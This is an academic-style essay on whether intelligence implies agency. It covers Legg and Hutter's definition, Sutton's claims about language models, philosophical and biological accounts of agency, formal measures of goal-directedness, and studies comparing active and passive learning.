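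The objection is stronger when the system has other priorities. A chess master who loses every game on purpose may need as much skill as one who wins every game, but earns no reward. Legg and Hutter seem aware of this, since they call the random agent the least intelligent "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". So a low score may reflect a lack of ability or a lack of interest in the reward.

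### How little agency the formula requires

Legg and Hutter count anything that receives signals and sends some back as an "agent", whatever happens inside it. Their examples include a person pressing buttons on a keyboard and a program that only prints the digits of a mathematical constant. They would give a high score to an impossibly large table that listed a good response to every situation, because they measure only performance.

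One of their examples shows that an agent need not influence anything except its own reward. A player guesses how many heads will come up when someone tosses two coins, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, while no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best strategy is always to guess one. A card with "1" written on it could carry out this strategy, and would count as an agent.

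If each coin instead lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of tosses and one head in 18%. A program that records the results will soon switch to guessing two, and will then win more than four times as often as the card. The program is a pure predictor, since its guesses don't affect the coins, and it may do nothing but count the results and report the most common one. It still counts as an agent under the formula, and its learning raises its score.

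The same approach works for any predictor. An environment that rewards accurate forecasts turns a weather program into an agent without changing its code. Other environments could reward AlphaFold for accurate protein shapes, or a language model for correct next words. Legg and Hutter intended something like this, since they wanted a measure that could cover chatbots and prediction algorithms as well as dogs, flies and robots.

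A predictor would not get the highest possible score, because in many environments the agent's actions affect what happens next. In one of these, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one on the next turn. An agent that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom. Legg and Hutter make a related criticism of a definition by W. D. Smith, which scores an agent on its answers to a series of set problems. They call a series like this a passive environment, and write that success in the real world "requires you to be more than an insightful spectator".

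This breadth makes the definition useful for measuring performance, because it can compare very different systems without first settling which of them want anything. But it also makes the claim that intelligence implies agency almost trivial. If everything that produces an output is an agent, then every intelligent system is an agent, but so are the piece of card, the calculator and the thermostat. The claim would be more informative if agency required a system to have goals of its own. The formula would not then support it, however, because it gives the same score to a system that wants the reward and to one that collects it without wanting anything.

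Legg and Hutter allow that something with no objective could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is a reason to give a system a task before measuring its intelligence, which is closer to the testing claim than to the definitional one.

### Sutton's argument about language models

Richard Sutton draws a much stronger conclusion from McCarthy's definition. In the abstract of a Stanford talk, Sutton (2023) described goals as "maximizing an externally received number (reward)", which is close to Legg and Hutter's account. In a conversation published by AIhub, he said that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition".

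*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes the related hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to produce abilities such as knowledge, learning and perception. Experiments could count against this hypothesis, whereas "almost by definition" signals a claim about what the word "intelligence" means.

In the September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that language models do not qualify. The argument can be set out as follows:

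1. Nothing is intelligent unless it has goals.
2. A goal has to concern changing the world.
3. Predicting the next word does not change the world.
4. So language models are not intelligent.

The conclusion requires the further assumption that predicting the next word is the only thing language models do that could count as pursuing a goal.

**Whether intelligence requires having goals.** Sutton says that something is intelligent "if it can achieve goals", quotes McCarthy with approval, and then says that "you have to have goals". The example of the retired locksmith shows why this last step needs an argument. Elsewhere in the interview, Sutton argues that without a goal there is no right or wrong thing to say, and so nothing that could count as knowledge. But Sutton also says that a prediction about the world has "ground truth", because we can compare it with what happens next. A forecast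 of rain is wrong if the day stays dry, whether or not the forecaster wanted anything. So knowledge requires a standard of correctness, but it is not clear that it also requires a goal.

The premise may seem more obvious to Sutton than to Patel because they have different examples in mind. Sutton said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and called language "a small veneer on the surface". Patel wanted to explain how humans reach the moon and make semiconductors, which no other animal does. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought the two had talked past each other, with Sutton taking infants as the model of intelligence and Patel taking science and engineering. It is much harder to leave goals out of a description of a squirrel's intelligence than out of a description of a mathematician's correct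 proof.

Patel first replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token, or piece of text. Sutton answered that this is not a goal because it doesn't change the world. Patel agreed that it is not a goal about the external world, and Sutton insisted that it is not a "substantive" goal at all.

Sutton's other remarks do not fit this restriction well. Sutton called the reward function "arbitrary", and thought that an agent's reward should depend partly on how much its understanding of its environment improves. But an agent can come to understand a forest better without changing it. Sutton also granted that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof, and finding a proof does not obviously change the world either. Perhaps Sutton means only that the system's actions must affect what happens to it next. This requirement is more plausible, but it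 makes the argument depend on whether a language model's outputs affect what happens to the model next.

During the first stage of training, a language model's predictions do not change the text it is given. Sutton said, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." If the model expects "cat" and the text says "dog", the rest of the text is still about a dog. Patel compared each guess to "very short-horizon RL", meaning reinforcement learning that looks only a moment ahead, and to a child trying to say a word and getting it wrong. In a follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode is one token long. Legg and Hutter's framework allows this, since an environment can reward single guesses. But an episode that short ends before the guess can have the consequences Sutton finds lacking.

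When people use a model, its predictions do have consequences. Each token that the software adds becomes part of the model's next input, and a person may act on the answer. Sutton came close to saying this in the same exchange when he described the next token as "what the actions should be". But something can have effects without having a goal, as a tile does when it falls off a roof. So the consequences of a model's predictions remove one of Sutton's reasons for denying that models have goals, but they don't show that models have any.

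**Whether language models only predict words.** Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning as well as word prediction. Patel cited a model that won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Apart from his concession about proofs, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a mathematical system can compute the consequences of its assumptions, whereas a system in the physical world has to learn the consequences of its actions. This distinction may matter for how a system acquires knowledge, but it does not explain why a system could have goals only in mathematics.

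Models are also trained on tasks outside mathematics. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes companies that build practice environments in which models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. A model that fills in a spreadsheet changes something outside itself, and it was rewarded in training for doing this well. That is close to Sutton's own description of a goal as maximising a number received from outside.

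Sutton could still reasonably reply that the reward usually stops when training ends, whereas a squirrel goes on feeling hunger and pain throughout its life. Past rewards might leave a model with a goal, or only with habits that once earned rewards. His argument therefore needs evidence about what training left behind, beyond the fact that the model began by predicting text.

### Goals and the observer

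In earlier writing, Sutton counted more systems as having goals. In a 2016 post, Sutton asked what McCarthy's definition means by a goal, and whether a thermostat has one. According to Matuschak's summary of the post in *Rich Sutton*, Sutton adopted Dennett's idea that having a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone living in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its mechanism. According to a summary of Sutton's *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), a goal-achieving system is one "more usefully understood in terms of outcomes than in terms of mechanisms".

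The criterion gives different answers for different language models. If a model trained only to continue text is given the record of a chess game between two beginners, it will probably continue with beginners' moves, since such records usually do. Anyone who expected it to try to win would predict its moves badly, so Sutton's description of these models as mimics is more useful. With a coding agent, however, a user can predict much of what it will do by thinking of it as trying to make a program pass its tests, while a description of its billions of connection strengths would be no practical help. By the 2020 criterion, that user has good reason to say that the agent has a goal.

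Sutton's criterion is about usefulness to an observer, so describing the coding agent in this way counts even if it is merely convenient. If intelligence requires goals, and having a goal depends partly on the observer, then intelligence does too. The thermostat would be very slightly intelligent to the householder and not at all to the technician. In 2025, however, Sutton treated language models' lack of goals as a plain fact about them, which requires a stricter account of goals than the one he had published five years earlier.

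## What makes something an agent

Whether a language model has goals depends partly on how strictly "goal" is defined. Many software engineers say a program has a goal if it takes steps towards some result. Some philosophers of biology attribute goals only to systems that would fall apart if they stopped acting.

### Agents in software engineering

In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described a "weak notion of agency", which Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, identify as the one AI researchers inherited. A computer system has weak agency if it meets four conditions:

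1. Autonomy: it runs without someone directing each step.
2. Social ability: it communicates with people or with other agents.
3. Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time.
4. Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing a goal, instead of only responding.

Wooldridge and Jennings also described a strong notion of agency, which adds human-like states such as knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. The weak notion concerns only what a system does.

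The definition is easy to apply, except for the condition about initiative. Suppose an email assistant books a taxi whenever a flight confirmation arrives. Its user may think it shows initiative, but its programmer knows it follows one rule, triggered by the word "flight". Wilson and colleagues suggest that the line between reacting and taking the initiative may come from how people interpret behaviour.

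Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook defines an agent loosely, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting on its surroundings, which would include a thermostat. Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that such looseness now hinders research and policy, and proposes three minimum requirements. An agent must make lasting, measurable changes to its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep track of its environment from one interaction to the next. A basic chatbot fails because it only turns inputs into outputs, while a coding agent that edits files, runs tests and keeps notes should pass. Bent calls this quality "agenticness" and deliberately leaves "agency" to philosophers, so a system could meet all three requirements and still lack agency in a deeper sense.

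### A profile of seven capacities

Chai and Railton propose a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree, instead of a line dividing agents from non-agents.

| Capacity | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| Representation | Detect and represent its environment, its own state and the behaviours open to it |
| Pursuit of goals | Have or acquire goals or values, and direct energy or thought towards them |
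| Expectation | Assign expected values to the behaviours open to it |
| Decision-making | Select and start a behaviour using those values or some other criterion |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Form and carry out sequences of actions over time |
| Learning | Notice when results differ from expectations, and revise the expectations |
| Autonomy | Use the other six capacities more or less without outside control |

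A sponge larva and a robot vacuum cleaner both have a low agency profile. The larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. The vacuum cleaner maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as people remember how limited it is. A grain of sand in a current might follow the same path as the larva, but nothing about the grain organises its movement around a task.

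If agency is a profile of seven capacities, the question of whether intelligence implies agency becomes seven questions, each asking whether intelligence requires a particular capacity. Some are easy to answer because many people already consider representing, planning and learning parts of intelligence. A system that is good at these will score well for agency partly because the definitions of intelligence and agency overlap. The dispute with Sutton is mainly about whether intelligence requires the capacity to pursue goals, and a high score on the other six capacities does not settle it.

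### Acting for reasons

Philosophers of action usually start with people. Someone who raises a hand to greet a friend is acting, but if a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the hand rise, the movement is something that happens to the person. In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Wong uses this contrast to ask whether machines ever act.

The standard theory of the difference builds on the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets it out, a being has agency if it can act intentionally, which in Davidson's early version requires the following:

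1. The being wants something and believes that the action will help to bring it about.
2. This desire and belief make the action reasonable from the being's own point of view.
3. They cause the action, and cause it in the right way.

Later versions of the theory add intentions as states separate from desires and beliefs. The theory also covers unintentional actions that follow from intentional ones, such as alerting a burglar by turning on a light to see.

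The phrase "in the right way" is hard to define. Suppose a guest at a party wants to drop a glass to create a distraction, and this desire makes the guest so nervous that the glass slips. The desire caused the glass to fall, but the guest did not drop it intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls cases like this the most serious problem for the theory.

Another worry is that the theory's requirements are too strict. Davidson thought that only humans have the relevant beliefs and desires, because having them requires language. Dogs and babies would then not be agents. Many philosophers avoid this result by treating intentional action as one important kind of agency among several. Pacherie (2026) notes in *Agency* that starting from intentional action makes it hard to give a positive account of the simpler kinds.

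Davidson's requirement excludes dogs but does not obviously exclude language models, which use language fluently. But most defenders of the standard theory also require an agent to have the right internal states, with the right content, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have them.

Wong points out that having reasons of this kind already takes a degree of intelligence or understanding. If so, agency implies intelligence, whether or not intelligence implies agency. A critic who says that chatbots are not agents because they understand nothing would therefore be arguing in a circle if they then used this lack of agency to show that chatbots are not intelligent.

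### Agents that keep themselves in existence

A bacterium does not act for reasons, but it does something that no current chess engine does, which is to keep itself going. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), build an account of agency on this fact. They set three conditions, which they consider jointly sufficient:

1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the boundary.
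2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
3. Normativity: the system regulates this activity according to norms, meaning that some results count as better or worse for it.

They define an agent as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and thereby helps to sustain itself.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the membrane that separates it from the water. It propels itself towards the sugar instead of waiting for a current. Sugar is good for it and some chemicals are bad for it because of what they do to its metabolism. The second condition doesn't require the agent to supply all the energy, though. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings, and Barandiaran and colleagues want to count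 this as action.

This account explains what a bacterium has that a thermostat lacks. If the room freezes, the people in it suffer, but the thermostat is no worse off. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable or recurring ways, but the norms behind that stability have different origins. They consider even Barandiaran and colleagues' account too permissive, and reserve agency for systems that also adjust their behaviour in anticipation of possible futures.

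Barandiaran and colleagues defend the condition of individuality with a regress argument. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer in this way, the observer's own boundary would depend on another observer, without end. This shows only that some boundaries cannot come from observers, so a robot whose designer decided where it begins and ends might still be an agent.

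*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) applies the three conditions to ChatGPT and concludes that it fails them. People build and maintain it. Its developers choose the error measure that training reduces, and nothing bad happens to the model if it answers badly. It also waits for prompts. According to the paper, a harness can make the model more of a source of its own activity by letting its earlier outputs shape what it does next, but this doesn't change how it fares on the other two conditions.

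Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025) that none of the conditions explicitly requires being alive. A machine that had to repair and fuel itself might meet them. *Transforming Agency* also extends the idea from bodies to habits. A person's habits sustain one another and make up an identity, which the person then acts to preserve. This could explain why a hunger striker, who acts against bodily survival, is still an agent. But it makes the account less restrictive, since an agent can now sustain something other than a body.

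### The intentional stance

Sutton once adopted Daniel Dennett's idea that goals depend partly on the observer. Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. Someone taking the design stance relies on what it was built to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time they set. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and works out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. For Dennett, a thing has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour better than the other two do.

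*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a thrown stone "wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows one curve rather than another, but physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. A neural network that plays Go is more like the coding agent, because "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its connection strengths, even if the network reacts to each position without searching ahead.

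Most defenders of the standard theory of action reject this approach because they think a system has beliefs and desires only if it has the right internal states. Dennett's criterion also doesn't specify how much better a prediction has to be, or for whom. Orseau and colleagues and several other groups have tried to make the criterion precise.

### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues compare two explanations of the same behaviour. A "device" maps inputs to outputs by a rule. An "agent" has a goal and mostly chooses the best available action for reaching it. If both explanations are equally likely at the start, then:

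**P(agent, given the behaviour) = G ÷ (G + D)**

G is the probability of the observed behaviour under the goal-seeking explanation, and D is its probability under the mechanical explanation.

Suppose a creature lives in a corridor with food in the middle. An observer puts it at the left end, and it takes four steps to the right and reaches the food. The observer then puts it at the right end, and it takes four steps to the left and reaches the food again.

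The simplest mechanical explanation is that the creature goes right at each step with a fixed probability p. The probability of four right steps followed by four left steps is then p⁴ × (1 − p)⁴. Because the observer does not know p, averaging this probability over every value of p from 0 to 1 gives 1/630.

Under the goal-seeking explanation, the creature has one of three possible goals (reaching the food, the left end or the right end) and takes the best step towards its goal with a fixed but unknown probability.

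| Explanation | Steps that fit the goal | Probability of the eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the food | 8 of 8 | 1/9 |
| It wants the left end | 4 of 8 | 1/630 |
| It wants the right end | 4 of 8 | 1/630 |
| **Average of the three goals (G)** | | **0.038** |
| **Device with a fixed tendency to go right (D)** | | **0.0016** |

The probability that the creature is an agent is 0.038 ÷ (0.038 + 0.0016), or 96%.

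Suppose the observer learns that the creature can smell which side the food is on. A device could then have one tendency when the smell comes from the right and another when it comes from the left. Each set of four steps has an average probability of 1/5, so D rises to 1/25, or 0.04, and the probability that the creature is an agent falls to 49%, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. "Go towards the smell" is now about as good an explanation as "it wants the food", so the creature is in the same position as the thermostat.

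Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent explanation, the triangle was trying to reach one of the balloons, while under the device explanation it could respond only to the square in front of it and its own last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were over 900 to 1 in favour of the agent explanation. They also favoured it when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so something can count as an agent even if it pursues its goal inefficiently. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the odds strongly favoured the device explanation.

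The result for wall-following depends on which goals the experiment considered. The triangle could be described as wanting to avoid walls, but that goal was not included. Orseau and colleagues reply that a simple reactive rule explains the behaviour without any intentions. This is plausible, but the experiment did not compare that explanation with a goal of avoiding walls.

Allowing more kinds of mechanism also blurs the distinction between agents and devices. If a device can be any computer program, it can include a general procedure for pursuing goals. The device explanation then needs only a fixed amount of extra code to match any agent, however complicated the agent's behaviour is. To keep the distinction, Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising explanations that take a long time to compute.

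### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the same idea of Dennett's but compare the goal-seeking explanation with pure chance. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row with cheese on the left or the right. It can see where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. They calculate its "maximum entropy goal-directedness" in three steps:

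1. Choose a possible goal, here getting the cheese.
2. For each level of success at that goal, find the most random behaviour that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its goal and its competence.
3. Find which of these predicts the mouse's real behaviour best, and measure how much better it does than guessing at random.

If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability p, the score is ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where ln is the natural logarithm.

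| Probability of moving towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because avoiding it every time is just as unlikely to happen by chance. The chess master who loses every game on purpose would therefore score high on this measure, but low under Legg and Hutter's formula.

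MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score has three properties. Doubling the value of every outcome does not change it. It is zero for random behaviour and reaches its maximum if the system always takes the single best action, or always the single worst one. It is also zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. A weather program's forecasts don't change the weather, so it has no goal-directedness towards rain. This fits Sutton's insistence that a goal must involve an effect on the world.

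But the result changes if the goal is for the forecast to match the weather, because the program does affect its own forecasts. MacDermott and colleagues warn that if the possible goals can concern a system's own outputs, any system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the maximum score, since its goal could be to produce exactly those outputs. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal little.

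They also tested the measure on a simulated agent crossing a grid beside a cliff. The agent's score fell as they made its moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, because a larger target is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

This test differs from Orseau and colleagues' because its comparison is with chance. A creature that always walks straight to the food gets the maximum score whether or not it can smell, and a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature scores about the same. The score measures how much a goal narrows down what a system will do, but a high score doesn't rule out a simple mechanism that explains the behaviour equally well.

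### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their case has five main premises:

1. Behaviour does not always distinguish pursuing a goal from being unable to affect it.
2. Behaviour does not settle which of many similar goals a system has.
3. When several agents respond to one another, measuring their goals takes too much computation.
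4. Looking inside the system does not solve these problems.
5. If having a goal is a matter of useful prediction, several different interpretations can be equally correct.

They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model that someone has chosen to describe it with.

For the first premise, they imagine the mouse in a grid with no cheese, where every path is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as searching perfectly. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. These examples are weak objections to MacDermott and colleagues' measure. If every move leads to an equally good result, knowing the goal predicts the mouse's moves no better than chance, and the score is zero. That score does not prove that the mouse has no interest in cheese, but MacDermott and colleagues themselves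 say that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none.

The second premise is much stronger. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, any food, or relief from hunger. Experimenters can separate some of these, for instance by offering bread, but there are always finer distinctions they have not tested. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if moving can relieve the mouse's hunger only by getting it the cheese, the mouse must score at least as high for wanting cheese as for wanting relief. So the score cannot show that the mouse wants the cheese only as a means to relief.

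To support the third premise, Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each watching what the other does. The best move for each depends on the other's strategy, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but it does not show that there is no fact to find. No computer can check every possible game of chess, but there is still a fact about whether White can force a win from the opening position.

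The fourth premise rests on two arguments and an experiment. Very different internal mechanisms can produce the same goal, so there may be no common sign of it. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse searching for cheese represents only "something yellow". In the experiment, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's connection strengths which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because sorting points into groups is barely a goal. Each network had also learned one task and not the other, and anyone could have found out which by giving it some points to sort.

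The fifth premise matters most, and some defenders of Dennett's approach accept it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that agency always depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices about where the system ends, what causes its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a principle, which the paper says observers must supply.

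Agency can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion. A passenger walking along a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and people who agree on the frame can measure either. Likewise, in the corridor example, anyone who accepts the list of goals and mechanisms will get the same probability. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) uses another exact method, checking whether a system's physical workings are consistent with reading its internal states as beliefs and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs, rather than comparing predictions. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops a similar mathematical theory for states that combine features of beliefs and desires.

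Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that defining agency relative to a frame makes it a property of a perspective rather than of the system. The comparison with speed only partly answers this objection, because physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency and admit that it is unclear how to choose a frame.

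Still, observers can differ in what they know as well as in their perspective. The two probabilities for the creature in the corridor differ because one observer knows that it can smell, which is a fact about the creature. It is also a fact that a bacterium dies without food. Abel and colleagues apply their argument to Barandiaran and colleagues' account too, and they may be right that calling survival the bacterium's goal requires a further choice. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings, which is close to what defenders of relative measures want.

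### How the eight cases come out

The table applies each account to the eight cases. Several verdicts are debatable, especially where a system meets only some of the conditions.

| Case | Weak agency | Seven capacities | Acting for reasons | Biological autonomy | Intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Very low | No | No | Borderline |
| Bacterium | Partly | Low | No | Yes | Borderline |
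| Pocket calculator | No | Very low | No | No | No |
| Chess engine | Partly | Moderate, but only in chess | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| Protein-structure predictor | No | Very low | No | No | No |
| Language model that only answers | No | Low to moderate | Disputed | No | Often |
| The same model as a coding agent | Yes | Fairly high | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Human | Yes | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **If the answering model is intelligent, can intelligence still imply agency?** | **No** | **Only to a low degree** | **Disputed** | **No** | **Possibly** |

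The bacterium is a borderline case under the intentional stance because the simple rule that it turns less often while sugar is increasing predicts its path about as well as the idea that it wants sugar. The answering model fails the weak notion of agency because it waits for questions and takes no initiative. But people can often predict a chatbot's answers by assuming that it is trying to help, so it may count as an agent under the intentional stance. In that case, it is not a counterexample to the claim that intelligence implies agency.

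Someone who denies that the answering model is intelligent can run the same test with the chess engine or the coding agent. On the biological account, none of these machines is an agent, so anyone who accepts one of them as intelligent must reject the claim that intelligence implies agency. But on the intentional stance, the chess engine and the coding agent are agents, so neither is a counterexample.

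People can easily switch between accounts of agency in the middle of an argument. A critic might say that chatbots cannot be intelligent because they have nothing at stake, and then point to coding agents as proof that machines become agents as they become more intelligent. The first claim relies on biological autonomy, a standard by which coding agents are not agents.

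## Whether intelligence can be acquired without acting

The learning claim is that nothing can become intelligent without acting. Here, acting only means changing something and finding out what happened, so a coding agent acts when it runs a test, even if it has nothing at stake. Sutton's insistence on learning from experience is one version of the claim, and others have supported it with arguments about evolution, causation and relevance.

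### The argument from evolution

Chai and Railton argue from the history of life:

1. The earliest organisms had to secure what they needed to survive and reproduce.
2. Acting helps with this, because an organism that acts can compare the result with what it expected and correct itself.
3. Over time, organisms evolved that could solve more kinds of problem in more environments, and this flexible problem-solving is what we call intelligence.
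4. So intelligence could emerge only together with agency.

They add that "exercising agency is always at the same time a form of experimentation", since an action can turn out differently from what the agent expected. Their example from AI is AlphaZero, whose developers said it played better as they removed human input.

This is a plausible account of how animals became intelligent, but it describes only one route. Eyes evolved in animals that used them to find food and avoid predators, yet a camera can form an image without doing either. The argument is also about whole lineages, whereas the claim about learning is about each learner. A foal can stand within hours of birth, mostly because of how its ancestors evolved rather than anything it has tried. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories, without running any experiments itself. So the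 history of life suggests that somebody had to act at some point, but not that every intelligent thing must have acted.

### The argument from causation

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2023) gives a different argument in an excerpt from the book *Free Agents*:

1. General intelligence requires knowing what causes what, because this is what allows an animal to cope with unfamiliar situations.
2. Passive observation cannot provide this knowledge. It comes from intervening.
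3. So a system that only receives data will not become generally intelligent.

Suppose a researcher asks 100 adults in a village whether they go for a walk every day and whether they are usually cheerful.

| | Cheerful | Not cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Walks every day | 40 | 10 |
| Does not walk every day | 10 | 40 |

Of the people who walk, 80% are cheerful, compared with 20% of those who don't. Similarly, 80% of the cheerful people walk, compared with 20% of the others. Walking may make people cheerful, being cheerful may make people walk, or good health may cause both. Asking another 10,000 people would not show which explanation is right if the proportions stayed the same.

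The researcher could instead pick 100 people at random and persuade them to walk, then pick another 100 and find a way to cheer them up.

| What is true | Number cheerful when all 100 walk | Number walking when all 100 are cheered up |
|---|---|---|
| Walking causes cheerfulness | 80 | 50 |
| Cheerfulness causes walking | 50 | 80 |
| Good health causes both | 50 | 50 |

The three explanations fit the survey equally well but predict different results here. Kevin Mitchell is right that observation usually isn't enough to identify causes, though it sometimes is, especially with further assumptions.

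The conclusion still doesn't follow, because it does not matter who intervenes. Anyone can learn that walking cheers people up by reading the researcher's results, without persuading anybody to walk. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) apply this argument to language models in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They point out that the data in a scientific paper come from interventions whether we wrote the paper or only read it. The text that models learn from includes many experiments and many descriptions of how people debugged a program. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-4 identified which of two things causes the other substantially better than chance. It attributes this to patterns in scientific writing, which match real causes because the writers understood those causes.

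### Learning how to experiment by imitation

Such a model might only have memorised a list of causes and fail in a new situation. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with a simulated system of five quantities, A to E, whose connections changed from one round to the next. In each round, a player could set each quantity once and see how the others changed, and then had to make one quantity as large as possible.

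The AI learned only by imitating recordings of an expert player, and in all of these recordings D had no effect on E. When it then played for itself in systems where D strongly affected E, it discovered the connection by experimenting and scored close to the maximum. In a version with ten quantities, it learned to experiment only on the five marked as relevant, even when it had never seen that combination.

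They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward. After four worked examples covering two of these features, it could also solve rounds where the third determined the reward, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These systems were small and had a predefined set of possible actions. Lampinen and colleagues also say that active learning can be substantially more effective than passive learning. They found that their imitator had to intervene during the test to learn about a new system, because observing was not enough. However, it had learned how to experiment without ever doing an experiment.

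### When two learners receive the same data

If records can replace a learner's own actions, someone who watches an experiment should learn as much as the person who performs it. Researchers have tested this by pairing an active learner with a passive one that receives the same information.

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens could learn to guide their movements by sight without walking around. They used ten pairs of kittens raised mostly in the dark. For three hours a day, one kitten in each pair walked around a lit carousel in a harness. A mechanism transferred its movements to a small carriage holding the other kitten, which saw much the same things without walking. Held and Hein later placed the kittens on a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop visible on one side and a deep drop on the other. The active kittens stepped down on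 the shallow side, while the passive ones did not distinguish between the two sides. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens behaved normally.

In a 1970 follow-up, Hein and colleagues gave each kitten both roles. Each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried. It later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second, so the failure was not due to general timidity. But other researchers struggled to replicate the original result. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues suspected that the carried kittens had paid less attention. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch, and these kittens learned to judge depth without walking. Someone who thinks learning requires action can reply that paying attention is also something the kitten does, but this is a much weaker requirement than moving around.

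Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with neural networks. One network played Atari video games while a second, with the same design, learned from the same data in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive network generally failed to learn well, which can't be explained by boredom. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to untested errors. If the active network overrates a move, it tries the move, gets a low score and lowers its estimate. The passive network may overrate a different move that the active one hardly ever makes, so the data contain few examples that would correct the error.

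The gap between the two networks shrank considerably when 10–20% of the passive network's data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. It also shrank greatly, and in some games closed, when the passive network learned to copy the active one's ratings of every possible move. These ratings play a role similar to that of explanations in Lampinen and colleagues' work. Annotations on a master's chess games likewise help a student see why the alternatives were bad, which the master's moves alone don't show.

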